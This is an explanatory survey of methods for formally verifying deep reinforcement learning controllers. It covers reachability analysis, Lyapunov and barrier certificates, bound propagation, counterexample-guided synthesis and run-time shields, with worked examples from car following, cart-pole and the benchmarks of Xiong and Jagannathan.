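# Verified controllers for deep reinforcement learning: methods, scalability and the cost in performance

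## Learned controllers and what it means to verify one

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program runs a system many times, usually in simulation, scores each run, and adjusts the controller to raise the scores. In deep reinforcement learning the controller is a neural network, a function built from layers that each take weighted sums of their inputs and apply a simple nonlinear operation to the results. Training sets the weights, so nobody writes down what the network should do in each situation, and it is hard to work that out from the weights afterwards. This matters far more in a car or a drone, where one bad decision in a million can kill someone, than in a video game.

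Verifying a controller means proving that it meets a stated requirement in every situation that a mathematical model of the system allows. A computer usually finds the proof. The methods come from control theory and the formal verification of software, both much older than deep learning. Most of the difficulty is in making these methods work on neural networks.

### A car behind another car

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) studies a neural network that drives a car on a single straight lane and must not hit the vehicle ahead. The *state* is everything the model tracks, which here is the position and speed of both cars. The *action* is what the network does, which here is to brake, hold the car's speed or accelerate. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state xₜ and an action uₜ into the next state, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ).

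A *controller*, which the reinforcement learning literature calls a policy, is a function π from states to actions. Substituting the controller into the dynamics gives the *closed loop*, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), in which the network's action changes the state and the new state determines the network's next action. The controller does not determine what the lead car does. Prebet and colleagues let the lead car pick any acceleration within its physical limits at any moment, so a proof has to cover all of its choices.

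After each step, the training program assigns a *reward*, a number that is high for progress and low for a crash. The total over a drive is the *return*, and training aims to increase the average return. Reward and safety can conflict. In the cruise-control task of *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), the goal is to follow the lead car as closely as possible without crashing, so the highest-reward states are right next to the forbidden ones.

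### Why a high return proves little

Prebet and colleagues trained their network in highway-env, a public driving simulator. They then tested it behind a car that braked hard, with the network's own car limited to the weakest braking the specification permits. It crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. Ordinary traffic in the simulator rarely makes emergency stops, so the network's training had included almost none.

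A decent test would catch that, but the retrained network's failures were harder to find. During retraining, the other cars began an emergency stop with 15% probability in each control round, and most drives started from positions where a crash was still avoidable. The retrained network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car. A verifier then ran for 1.9 hours and found 11,059 separate regions of the state space in which the network's action broke the safety condition. Simulating from one state in each region produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

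Both results can be true because a thousand runs without a crash show, at 95% confidence, that the crash rate is below about 0.3%, and only for drives drawn the same way as the test drives. They give no information about starting positions that the sampling never reaches. The average return is even less sensitive to rare crashes. The retrained network averaged 16.08 points with a spread of 0.07. If it crashed once in 10,000 drives and each crash forfeited all 16 points, the average would fall by 0.0016, far less than the spread. Training to increase the average return therefore gets almost no signal to eliminate such crashes.

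The pattern also appears in systems other than cars. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, trained a network to steer an airship through gusts. It did very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it failed in unlikely winds.

One response is to test harder. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued that standard evaluation is so inefficient at finding rare catastrophes that it creates a false sense of safety, and proposed searching for failures adversarially. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) tests agents that are already almost flawless by devoting the test budget to harder tasks, where failures are more likely. Researchers call this kind of search *falsification*. It can show that a controller is unsafe by finding a single failure, but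 however long it runs without finding one, failures may remain. Ruling them out requires a proof.

### One decision, or the whole drive

The easiest property to prove about a network concerns a single decision. Given a set X of inputs and a set Y of bad outputs, a verifier checks whether the network maps any input in X to an output in Y. It can do this without a model of the physics. For the car, X might be "the lead car is 20 metres ahead and stationary, give or take the sensor error", and Y "the network does not brake".

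*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification and distinguishes it from multi-step verification, which covers the closed loop over time. A controller can pass at every step and still fail over a long run as small errors build up. For example, a car that holds its speed while the gap ahead shrinks makes no decision that looks alarming by itself until braking no longer helps.

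Marzari and colleagues sort the field by temporal scope, by whether methods are formal or probabilistic, and by the strength of the guarantee. Formal methods cover every case, while probabilistic ones bound or estimate how likely a violation is. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a controller that violates the requirement in the model. It is complete if, given enough time, it also settles every case. Some tools also enumerate the unsafe regions, as the car's verifier did, which helps with debugging and retraining but takes more computation. The survey's speed comparisons cover only single-decision problems, since multi-step verification still has no standard benchmarks.

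A proof about the closed loop also has a *horizon*, the number of steps or length of time for which it holds. Teuber and colleagues point out that time-bounded proofs often cover seconds rather than minutes or hours, but a cruise control must be safe however long the trip lasts. The ideal is therefore a guarantee with an unlimited horizon. A check on single decisions can also provide one if somebody has first proved the right fact about the dynamics, as the section on certificates below explains, so the classification is not completely strict.

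### What the proof is a proof of

A *specification* states precisely what the closed loop must always avoid or eventually reach. Three kinds of specification cover most work on learned controllers.

- **Safety:** from every allowed starting state, the loop never enters an unsafe set. For the car, the two positions never come closer than one car length.
- **Reach-avoid:** the loop eventually enters a target set and stays out of the unsafe set on the way. The car closes up to a chosen following distance without hitting anything.
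- **Stability:** the loop settles at a target state and returns there after a disturbance. The starting states from which it is certain to settle form the *region of attraction*.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal logics, which are formal languages that can express richer requirements. For example, a robot must keep visiting two offices and never enter a meeting room while it is occupied. Formulas in more expressive languages are generally harder to check.

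A specification must also exclude starting states from which no controller could avoid failure. For example, a car that starts one metre behind a stationary truck at motorway speed will crash whatever its controller does, so a verifier that included this state would reject every network.

### Pushing sets of states forward

*Reachability analysis* simulates the closed loop with sets of states instead of single states. It starts with a set X₀ that holds every permitted starting state, then computes the set of all states that the closed loop can enter after one step, after two steps, and so on. If none of these *reachable sets* intersects the unsafe set within N steps, the controller is safe for a horizon of N.

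The exact reachable set of a neural network control loop is usually infeasible to compute, so tools compute an *over-approximation*, a simpler shape, often a box, that is guaranteed to contain the true set. This keeps the method sound, because if the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set. But it can cause false alarms. When the over-approximation touches the unsafe set, either the controller is unsafe or the over-approximation is too large, and the computation alone doesn't show which. The analysis can also run backwards, from the unsafe set to all the states that might lead into it.

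Boxes drawn around the reachable set tend to grow even when the set itself does not. Suppose a system only rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, so that its true reachable set, a square, never changes size. The smallest upright box around the tilted square is √2 times as wide as the square, and the next step rotates the whole box, including the corners outside the true set. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the true set. Specialists call this the wrapping effect, and Manganaris and colleagues name it as a major source of error in the early tools for neural controllers. Later tools slow the growth, but do not stop it, by tracking more flexible shapes or replacing the network with a polynomial plus an error bound. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug dosing, treats the build-up of error as a fundamental barrier to unlimited guarantees from closed-loop reachability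 tools.

If the over-approximated set at some step fits entirely inside the starting set, the guarantee holds forever, but growing boxes make this hard to achieve. The approach is in active use for finite horizons. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools worked on 12 benchmark problems in the 2026 round of the field's yearly friendly competition.

### Certificates: one step instead of a trajectory

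A *certificate* is a function of the state that can prove a controller safe or stable without analyzing long trajectories. If the function meets a condition on every step, safety or stability follows for all time by induction.

For stability the certificate is a *Lyapunov function* V, which one can picture as the energy left in the system. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the discrete-time condition as follows. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and for some constant κ > 0

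V(g(x)) − V(x) ≤ −κ V(x)

for every x in a set S that the loop never leaves. Each step then removes at least a fraction κ of the energy. After t steps at most (1 − κ)ᵗ V(x₀) is left, so the state must approach the target, and S belongs to the region of attraction.

In a one-dimensional example, the closed loop is g(x) = x/2 + x², the target is 0, and the candidate certificate is V(x) = x². Since g(x) = x(½ + x), each step multiplies V by (½ + x)². For |x| < 0.45 that factor is below 0.9025, so the condition holds with κ = 0.0975. Each step also shrinks |x|, so every trajectory that starts between −0.45 and 0.45 stays in that interval and converges to 0. The true region of attraction runs from −1 to 0.5. A valid certificate gives an inner approximation of this region, and a symmetric V like this one can certify at most the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, so much of the skill is in finding a V whose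 shape fits the region better.

Verifiers work on boxes, and a check that the energy falls everywhere in a box usually fails near the edges, even when a good certificate exists. Li and colleagues therefore take S to be the part of the box where V is below some level ρ. The verifier then has to show that, for every x in the box with V(x) < ρ, the energy falls as stated and the next state is still in the box. Together, these two conditions ensure that the state never leaves S.

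The certificate for safety is a *barrier function* B. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) requires B to be at most zero on every starting state, positive on every unsafe state, and non-increasing along the loop's trajectories. B therefore starts at or below zero on each trajectory and stays there, so the system is safe at every time step.

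The third part can be weakened to require only that B(g(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0, so the value of B may rise as long as it does not rise above zero. In continuous time, Li and colleagues use the opposite sign, with a function h that is positive inside the safe set, and require ∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α h(x) for some α > 0. The left-hand side is the rate at which h, the safety margin, changes. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it may not shrink at the boundary, where h = 0.

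The car needs this freedom, because speeding up when the road ahead is empty uses up margin and does no harm. Prebet and colleagues built their safe set on stopping distances. Let p and v be the position and speed of the network's car, q and w those of the lead car, L the length of a car, b the braking that the network's car can always deliver, and c the hardest braking of the lead car. The safe set consists of the states with

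p + L ≤ q and p + v²/(2b) + L < q + w²/(2c).

The cars are at least one car length (L) apart now, and would still be if both braked to a stop, with the lead car braking as hard as it can (c) and the follower only as hard as it is sure to manage (b). For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with b = 5 and c = 8 metres per second squared and L = 5 metres. The follower needs 90 metres to stop and the lead car needs 56.25, so their positions must differ by more than 38.75 metres.

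If the car does anything other than brake, it must continue that action until the network next runs, up to T seconds later. Holding an acceleration a for that time takes a further (vT + aT²/2)(1 + a/b) metres. With T = 1, holding speed takes 30 metres and accelerating at 5 m/s² takes 65. So at 50 metres the car may only brake, at 80 metres it may also hold its speed, and at 110 metres any action is permitted.

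Prebet and colleagues proved that the permitted actions keep the car in the safe set for ever, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. Verifying a network then only requires showing that its output is a permitted action in every state of the safe set, without using trajectories. The retrained network failed this check in 11,059 regions.

### How a computer bounds a network

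Both kinds of proof require bounding a function over a box of states. Reachability analysis needs bounds on g. A certificate condition becomes an inequality such as F(x) = (1 − κ)V(x) − V(g(x)) ≥ 0, where F contains the controller, the dynamics and perhaps a second network for V. *Bound propagation* computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds by passing them through each elementary operation of the function in turn. Unlike sampling, it can prove that an inequality holds at all of the infinitely many points in the box.

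The simplest kind uses interval arithmetic. For example, F(x) = x − x² has a true range of [0, 0.25] for x between 0 and 1, with its peak at x = 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds x and x² separately, each by [0, 1], and subtracts them as if they were independent. This gives bounds of [0 − 1, 1 − 0], or [−1, 1]. They are correct but too loose to be much use, because they combine x = 0 in one term with x = 1 in the other, which no actual input does.

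*Branch and bound* tightens the bounds by cutting the box in two and bounding F on each half, which excludes some of the impossible combinations. On [0, 0.5] the square lies in [0, 0.25], and the bounds on F become [−0.25, 0.5]. On [0.5, 1] the square lies in [0.25, 1], and the bounds become [−0.5, 0.75].

The method saves work by splitting only the intervals whose bounds do not yet prove the claim. Suppose the claim is F(x) > −0.1. Neither half's bound is tight enough to prove it, so the method splits both. Three of the four quarters then have lower bounds of at least −0.0625, which is enough, so only [0.75, 1] needs more work. Two further splits near the right-hand end complete the proof with six pieces, whereas equal halving throughout would have needed sixteen. The method would never finish proving F(x) ≥ 0, because F is exactly zero at x = 1 and the interval bound on the last piece is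 always slightly below zero. Lyapunov conditions cause the same problem at the target state, where both sides are zero, so verifiers allow a small tolerance or exclude a tiny neighbourhood of that state.

Linear bounds do better because they keep track of x. Instead of a plain number, the method computes a flat function that stays below F on the whole box:

F(x) ≥ a·x + b.

The right-hand side is smallest at a corner of the box, where each coordinate with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its range and each coordinate with a negative coefficient is at the upper end. This minimum is easy to find in any number of dimensions. On the unit square, for example, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 is smallest at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, where it equals −2. If the minimum is positive, F is positive on the entire box.

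Linear bounds give the exact range of F(x) = x − x² on [0, 1] in one pass, with no cuts. On this interval, the curve x² lies below the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so x² ≤ x and F(x) ≥ x − x = 0. It also lies above its tangent at the midpoint, so x² ≥ x − 0.25 and F(x) ≤ 0.25. In both bounds the two x terms cancel, which they cannot do in interval arithmetic.

The same method applies to networks, one operation at a time. Weighted sums are already linear, so handling them loses no precision. The usual nonlinear step is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If its input is certain to be positive, or certain to be negative, the ReLU is also linear. If the input can range from −1 to 3, the output lies between a lower line, αx, and an upper line, 0.75(x + 1), where the verifier can choose any slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier works back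 from the output, substituting these lines layer by layer until only the input is left. At each unit, the sign of the coefficient determines whether it uses the lower or the upper line. According to Li and colleagues, the whole pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

A real network has many such uncertain units and their errors add up, so verifiers combine linear bounds with branch and bound. Splitting a box into smaller pieces tightens the linear bounds and moves some units into the range where they are exactly linear. One such verifier, α,β-CROWN, first runs a quick search for a counterexample, then tries one pass of linear bounds, and starts splitting only if both are inconclusive. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It either finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time without an answer, which is always possible because the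 problem is NP-hard.

### Finding the certificate

These checks require a certificate. One can be derived from textbook mechanics for two cars on a straight road, but for most learned controllers nobody knows a suitable V or B. Researchers therefore use a neural network as the certificate too, and train it to satisfy the conditions at sampled states. Manganaris and colleagues note that the result may be invalid, either because the chosen family of functions contains no valid certificate or because training enforced the conditions at the samples but missed states between them.

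*Counterexample-guided synthesis*, or CEGIS, repairs the second fault with a loop:

1. A learner proposes a candidate that meets the conditions on a finite collection of states.
2. A verifier searches the whole domain for a state where the candidate fails.
3. If there is provably no such state, the candidate is a certificate and the loop ends. Otherwise the failing state joins the collection and the learner tries again.

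In the one-dimensional example above, the learner might first propose that V(x) = x² falls for all |x| < 1. The verifier returns x = 0.8, which the loop sends to 1.04, further from the target. The learner shrinks the region to |x| < 0.7, and the verifier returns x = 0.6, which goes to 0.66. When the region is |x| < 0.45, the verifier proves that no violation exists. In practice the learner adjusts the thousands of weights in V, and often those of the controller too, so a counterexample can change the controller's behaviour as well as the proof.

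The verifier in the second step has to be sound. A fast search by gradient descent is good at finding counterexamples, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exist. The loop is also not guaranteed to end in general. Li and colleagues add that the loop tends to need specially designed starting points, and that the final network may satisfy the conditions but still be hard to verify.

### Four strategies, three disagreements

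There are four broad ways to obtain a verified controller. The first and most cautious is to leave the large network unverified and prove properties of a simple backup controller. A *shield* then monitors the network at run time and replaces any action that could lead out of the set of states proved safe. The second is to restrict the controller to a form that a verifier can handle, or to repair a trained network until it passes verification. The third is to train the network together with its certificate, often by *certified training*, which minimises the verifier's guaranteed bound on violations over whole regions rather than only the violations at sampled points. The fourth, for systems too big for the other three, is to divide the task among several controllers or to divide the proof through *compositional verification*, which proves properties of the parts and combines them into a proof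 about the whole.

Advocates of these strategies disagree first about what makes verification so computationally demanding. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* argued for shields in 2020 by reporting that the best tools then available could not verify one network from its benchmarks in half an hour. Six years later, with better bounding methods and graphics processors, Li and colleagues verify neural controllers and neural certificates together. If the obstacle was slow tools, the case for leaving the network unverified weakens every year. If it is the number of state variables, faster tools will help only a little, and dividing the problem looks wiser.

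Supporters of shields and supporters of joint training also disagree about how much performance is lost by making a controller verifiable. Prebet and colleagues cut their retrained network to two layers of 16 neurons because the effort of listing counterexample regions grows exponentially with network size. Supporters of shields think this sacrifices performance and would keep the larger network. Supporters of joint training reply that a network trained from the start to be verifiable need not drive any worse, and that a shield also reduces performance each time it overrules a good action. The remaining dispute is over how far a proof about equations of motion applies to a real car, such as one with worn brakes on a wet road.

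## Verifying a simple backup controller that can override the network

Adding a shield to the car in the previous section could remove the need to verify its network. At every decision, the shield would check the network's choice against Prebet and colleagues' rule about permitted actions, and brake if the choice breaks the rule. Their proof then guarantees that the car never crashes in the model, whatever the network does.

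The main argument for shields is that the proof covers only a backup controller and the rule for switching to it. The proof therefore takes no more work for a network with a billion weights than for one with a hundred, and engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof. They can also run the shield during training, when the network's actions are close to random and most likely to do damage. If part of the proof fails, the shield becomes more restrictive, which reduces performance but not safety.

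The safety guarantee depends on having a proof. In *Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits*, Gohari, Djeumou and colleagues (2020) train a program to switch between a safe controller and a high-performing one, which makes dangerous behaviour rarer but does not rule it out.

### Shields for finite models

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, computed shields for models with a finite number of states. One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The learner has to save energy without being told how energy use depends on the water level.

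The method treats safety as a game. At each step the environment picks any flow within the limits, and the controller then picks a valve setting. An algorithm finds every state from which the controller can always avoid failure, whatever flows the environment picks. The shield forbids actions that could lead out of this set. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An opened valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out, so 93 litres is the highest level at which opening it is sure to keep the tank at or below 99.

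Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield blocks only actions that would risk a violation in some environment consistent with the model. The model can also be coarse. The tank's shield needs only the limits on the flows and ignores the heater.

The drawback is that the algorithm has to list the states. A continuous system has infinitely many, so researchers usually divide each state variable into intervals. With 100 intervals per variable, a system with four variables has 100 million cells and a system with ten has 10²⁰.

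### Checking the backup by simulation

A shield only has to check the states that the system visits, so Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, avoided listing all states. Before each action, a program simulates one step under the network and then up to N steps under the backup controller. It allows the network's action if the simulated path stays safe and reaches a set of states in which the backup can provably keep the system forever. Otherwise, the backup acts.

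Safety follows by induction if the system starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup can safely reach that final set within N steps. If the program accepts the network's action, the next state is recoverable because the simulation has confirmed it. If the program rejects the action, the backup takes the next step along a safe path that already exists, so the next state is also recoverable.

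Bastani built the backup from two parts. A recovery policy steers the system towards a state of rest, such as a robot standing still, and a second controller keeps it there. Only the second controller needs a proof in advance. The recovery policy can be another neural network because the simulation checks it at every step.

The experiment used the cart-pole, a standard task in which a controller moves a cart while keeping a pole upright on top of it. Bastani trained the network on 200-step runs, and at that length it was safe with or without a shield, though the shielded version did not travel as far. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the unshielded network spent almost all its time in unsafe states, while the shielded one stayed safe throughout. With a shield that lacked the recovery policy, the cart was also safe but hardly moved, because it could not leave the small region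 around rest.

This method needs exact, deterministic dynamics because a simulation follows a single path. The proof for the region around rest also requires the dynamics to be polynomial. The cart-pole's dynamics are not, so Bastani used a close polynomial approximation and acknowledged that the theoretical guarantee does not strictly hold in such cases.

### A backup made of linear controllers

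Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the long computation back to before deployment, allowed for noise, and verified shields for systems with hundreds of state variables. In exchange they assumed linear dynamics:

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + Δt(Aₜsₜ + Bₜaₜ) + w

Here sₜ is the state, aₜ the action and Δt the length of a step. The matrices Aₜ and Bₜ are known, and w is random noise whose components stay within known bounds. With a linear backup controller, a = Ks, the closed loop is

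sₜ₊₁ = Tₜsₜ + w, where Tₜ = I + Δt(Aₜ + BₜK).

One multiplication by a matrix therefore moves the system forward by one step, apart from the noise.

The controllers come from the *linear-quadratic regulator*, a standard method in control theory. It finds the matrix K that minimises the sum of sᵀQs + aᵀRa over a trajectory, where Q penalises distance from the target and R penalises effort. Xiong and Jagannathan randomly perturb Q, R, A and B and solve the problem again each time to get ten different controllers. A drone in shifting wind may need different controllers for gusts from the left and from the right.

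Earlier shields, including that of Zhu and colleagues (2019), used linear controllers that imitated the neural network. Xiong and Jagannathan tested this approach on a pendulum. They made 50 linear imitations of a network trained only for safety, and 35 passed verification. When the network's reward also encouraged it to keep moving, none of the 50 passed. This is good evidence for designing the backup independently of the network, at least when the task conflicts with safety.

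A single linear controller may not keep the system safe for every starting state, so a *selector* chooses one controller from the family every k steps. In the experiments, k is 100 and a run has M = 500 or 1,000 steps. The selector is a fixed schedule of five or ten choices, with 100,000 or 10 billion possible schedules respectively.

To check a schedule, the verifier computes the reachable set at each step. After t steps, the state is the product of t matrices times the starting state, plus the accumulated noise. The verifier can multiply the matrices first and apply their product once to the box of starting states, R₀, which avoids the wrapping effect described in the previous section.

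The next step is to bound the probability that the state is safe at step t. The starting state is uniformly distributed over R₀, and a linear map changes every volume by the same factor, the absolute value of its determinant. If the map halves the volume, the probability density doubles. Adding independent noise spreads the distribution out and cannot raise its peak. The density is therefore never more than

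U = 1 / (|det T| × volume of R₀),

where T is the product of the matrices so far. Multiplying U by the volume of the unsafe part of the reachable set gives an upper bound on the probability of being unsafe. Suppose that R₀ is an interval of length 2 and that the map halves lengths. The density is then at most 1, and if 0.05 of the reachable interval is unsafe, the state is safe with probability at least 0.95.

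The score of a schedule is the sum of these lower bounds over all M steps. A score of exactly M means that no reachable set overlaps the unsafe region, which is full verification. All the main results are of this kind, so there the probabilities serve mainly to guide the search. Three rules shorten it:

- **Too far behind.** A schedule's shortfall from a perfect score can only grow. If the best complete schedule so far is 2 short and another is already 3 short after 200 steps, the search drops every schedule that starts with the same two choices.
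- **Smaller is safer.** If two schedules have reached the same step and one has a reachable set inside the other's, the search drops the one with the larger set. Whatever keeps the larger set safe from then on would also keep the smaller one safe. The comparison ignores earlier steps, so it can discard a perfect schedule in favour of a flawed one, but this only costs time and cannot produce a false proof.
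- **Back inside an earlier set.** If every set so far is safe and the latest fits inside one from an earlier step of the same schedule, the search accepts the schedule. Repeating the controllers used in between keeps the state within sets that the verifier has already checked, provided that the dynamics do not change over time.

With these rules, the search usually examined fewer than 2,000 schedules. If it found no perfect one, the program generated a new family of controllers and started again.

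### How much freedom the network keeps

At run time, the shield computes the next state under the network's action and the next state under the backup's action, both without noise. It draws a box around the first state for the real noise w, and a larger box around the second for the noise w′ used in the proof. If the first box lies inside the second, the shield allows the network's action.

This check treats the network's disagreement with the backup as extra noise. The proof covers any disturbance up to w′, and the real disturbance uses up only w, so the network can push the state by the difference. For symmetric noise bounds the condition is

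|Δt B(a − a_backup)| ≤ w′ − w

in every coordinate of the state.

Suppose the state is s = 1, an action a leads to s + 0.1a, and the backup's action is −1. Let w′ = 0.015 and w = 0.005. The backup leads to 0.9, so the proof covers next states from 0.885 to 0.915. The network's action a leads to 1 + 0.1a, give or take 0.005, and the proof covers this whole range only if a is between −1.1 and −0.9. The network can therefore change the backup's action by at most 10% in either direction. If w′ were equal to w, the network could not change the action at all.

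The network has much more freedom inside R₀. Its action also goes ahead if every possible next state lies in R₀, because the backup can restart its schedule from there. A larger R₀ therefore makes the shield less intrusive, but it also enlarges the reachable sets, which are then harder to keep out of the unsafe region. The same trade-off applies to w′. When Xiong and Jagannathan raised it from 0.015 to 0.0175 for the pendulum, the average lower bound on safety fell from 1 to 0.97. The shielded network then broke the safety limits 13 times during training, and its return relative to an unshielded network rose from 2.65 to 3.14.

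Under a perfect schedule, the soundness theorem guarantees that if the system starts in R₀ and the shield filters every action, no state up to step M is unsafe. The proof is again by induction. If the network's action passes the check, the next state lies in the next verified set or in R₀. Otherwise the backup acts, and the next state lies in the next verified set by construction.

For the verification to be sound, the reachable sets must allow for noise that changes from step to step, because the network can deviate in a different direction each time. The published formula multiplies a single noise vector by a sum of matrices, which is right only for constant noise and can make the sets much too small. In the system sₜ₊₁ = −0.5sₜ + w, with w between −1 and 1, the state eventually stays within 0.67 of zero if the noise is constant, but changing noise can push it almost to 2.

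When the state returns to R₀, the backup must restart from the first controller in its schedule. If the dynamics are fixed, the original proof still applies. In the drone benchmark, the wind changes over time, so a restart at step 300 happens under different wind from that in the proof and would need a separate proof.

### Results on 24 benchmarks

Xiong and Jagannathan began with six systems that have between 2 and 28 state variables: a pendulum (2), a cart-pole (4), a drone in wind (6), a platoon of eight cars (15), an oscillator (18) and a helicopter (28). They made larger systems by stacking two, four or eight copies of each. They trained networks with and without the shield, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

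The shielded networks never broke a safety limit during training on any of the 24 benchmarks. Plain PPO broke limits on every one, with counts ranging from 3 for the oscillator to 3.55 million for eight drones.

After training, the shielded controllers earned a higher return than plain PPO on 19 of the 24 benchmarks. Their largest advantage was on the benchmark with four drones, where their return was 3.61 times as high. They did worse on the other five. They earned 64% of plain PPO's return with two cart-poles, 60% with four cart-poles, 76% with two car platoons and 60% with four car platoons.

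Shielding can raise the return, probably because the shielded network never entered an unsafe state during training. An unshielded network can in principle learn everything that a shielded one can, so the ratios compare only what PPO found in a limited amount of training. They don't show how the best possible controllers of each kind would compare.

The shielded controllers also outperformed the linear controllers used alone, by factors between 1.24 for eight helicopters and 30.58 for one car platoon. This is less surprising because the linear controllers aim only at safety, but it shows that the networks were still useful under the shield's restrictions.

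Verification of the smaller systems took about a second. The helicopters show how the time grows:

| Helicopters | State variables | Average time to a full proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 2.1 seconds |
| 2 | 56 | 5.5 seconds |
| 4 | 112 | 8.3 seconds |
| 8 | 224 | 70 seconds |
| 16 | 448 | 7.6 minutes |
| 32 | 896 | 49 minutes |
| 64 | 1,792 | timed out (limit of one hour) |

The time grows as roughly the 2.7th power of the number of variables between 224 and 896 variables. At that rate, 1,792 variables would take more than five hours, which is consistent with the timeout. By contrast, a grid with 100 cells per variable would grow 100-fold with each added variable. The times also vary a lot between runs. For 896 variables, the standard deviation over ten runs was 48 minutes, about as large as the average.

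The time taken does not depend only on the number of variables. Eight car platoons, with 120 variables, took 5 seconds, while eight oscillators, with 144 variables, took 39 seconds, mostly because the program often had to generate new families of controllers.

For comparison, Xiong and Jagannathan ran the tool of Zhu and colleagues, which verifies linear controllers with barrier functions, on 20 benchmarks with fixed dynamics. It found no verified controller within an hour on 13 of them. The comparison is not exact, because a barrier function proves safety for an unlimited time and also works for polynomial dynamics, while their reachable sets cover M steps of a linear system.

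### What the 896 dimensions consist of

The largest systems are less impressive than their size suggests, because no helicopter in the stack affects another's motion and no safety limit involves more than one helicopter. Xiong and Jagannathan build a stack by placing the single system's matrices along the diagonal of a larger matrix and filling the rest with zeros. They vary the copies slightly, scaling each one's control inputs and safety limits by random factors between 0.95 and 1.05.

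One could therefore verify the 32 helicopters one at a time, which at 2.1 seconds each would take a little over a minute instead of 49 minutes. Xiong and Jagannathan acknowledge that their method could handle the components separately and say that they stacked them to demonstrate scalability. The stacked problem is somewhat harder than 32 separate ones because a single schedule has to suit all the copies. Even so, the largest system in the experiments whose parts affect each other is the single helicopter, with 28 variables.

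That is still a respectable size. The method does not require zeros off the diagonal, so the matrix multiplications would work equally well for 896 variables that all affect each other. It is less clear whether ten randomly perturbed regulators would include a safe schedule for such a system, and the experiments do not test this.

Linearity is a more serious restriction. The equations for a real helicopter or pendulum are linear only near a chosen operating point. Xiong and Jagannathan suggest approximating a nonlinear system by a linear one that changes over time and counting the approximation error as noise. This is sound if the error has a known bound. But the error would add to w, and since the network's freedom is w′ − w, a large error would leave it little freedom. The horizon of 500 to 1,000 steps is a milder restriction because, for fixed dynamics, a return to R₀ starts a new period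 of M steps.

### Running the shield only where it is needed

A shield also takes computing time at every decision. Xiong and Jagannathan's shield adds little, because its check needs only a few matrix multiplications, but enforcing richer requirements can take much longer. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) studied shields that enforce 1,000 formulas of temporal logic. In Particle World, a simple task in which an agent moves across a plane and avoids obstacles, the shield raised the computing time of a run by a factor of 31 to 40, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

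Corsi and colleagues reduced this drawback by using the shield only where the network could not be verified. Their method splits the input space into boxes and uses random samples to estimate which are safe. Marabou, a sound and complete verifier for neural networks, then checks each box estimated to be safe, and the method treats any that fail as unsafe.

This left about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average in Particle World, so many that looking up the current input would have been slow. The method therefore merges neighbouring boxes into larger ones. The merged boxes can include some safe inputs, which makes the shield run more often than necessary, but they never leave out an unsafe input.

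Network verification has to prove much less when a shield can override the network than when verification is the only safeguard. The five Particle World networks that Corsi and colleagues selected had no collisions in 100 test runs, but Marabou found unsafe behaviour in all of them. An engineer who relied on verification alone would have had to reject all five. With a shield, all five are usable, and every region that Marabou can prove safe saves computing time.

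In Particle World, the shield was then active for 29% to 45% of the steps, and computing time fell by 41% to 65%. A run still took 13 to 22 times as long as one with no shield. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network and would have to be repeated after any retraining, so the shield is less independent of the network.

The other task was Mapless Navigation, in which a robot finds its way through an unknown arena using only its own sensors. Here the full shield multiplied the computing time by about 4.5. For three of the five networks, the guided shield was active in less than 4% of the steps and cut the time by 60% to 71%. For the other two, it was active more than half the time and cut the time by 20% to 25%. Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification in this task to save time and relied on the sampling estimate, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

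### Nonlinear systems

Two 2026 papers apply shields to nonlinear robots. They differ mainly in the backup controller, and comparing them shows how much a shield depends on it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives the uncertainty of each prediction, to learn the equations of motion from data. As in model predictive shielding, the program predicts where the backup would lead, but it tracks an ellipsoid of likely states at each step instead of a single path. It allows the network's action only if every ellipsoid stays in the safe set and the last one lies inside a region where the backup can keep the system.

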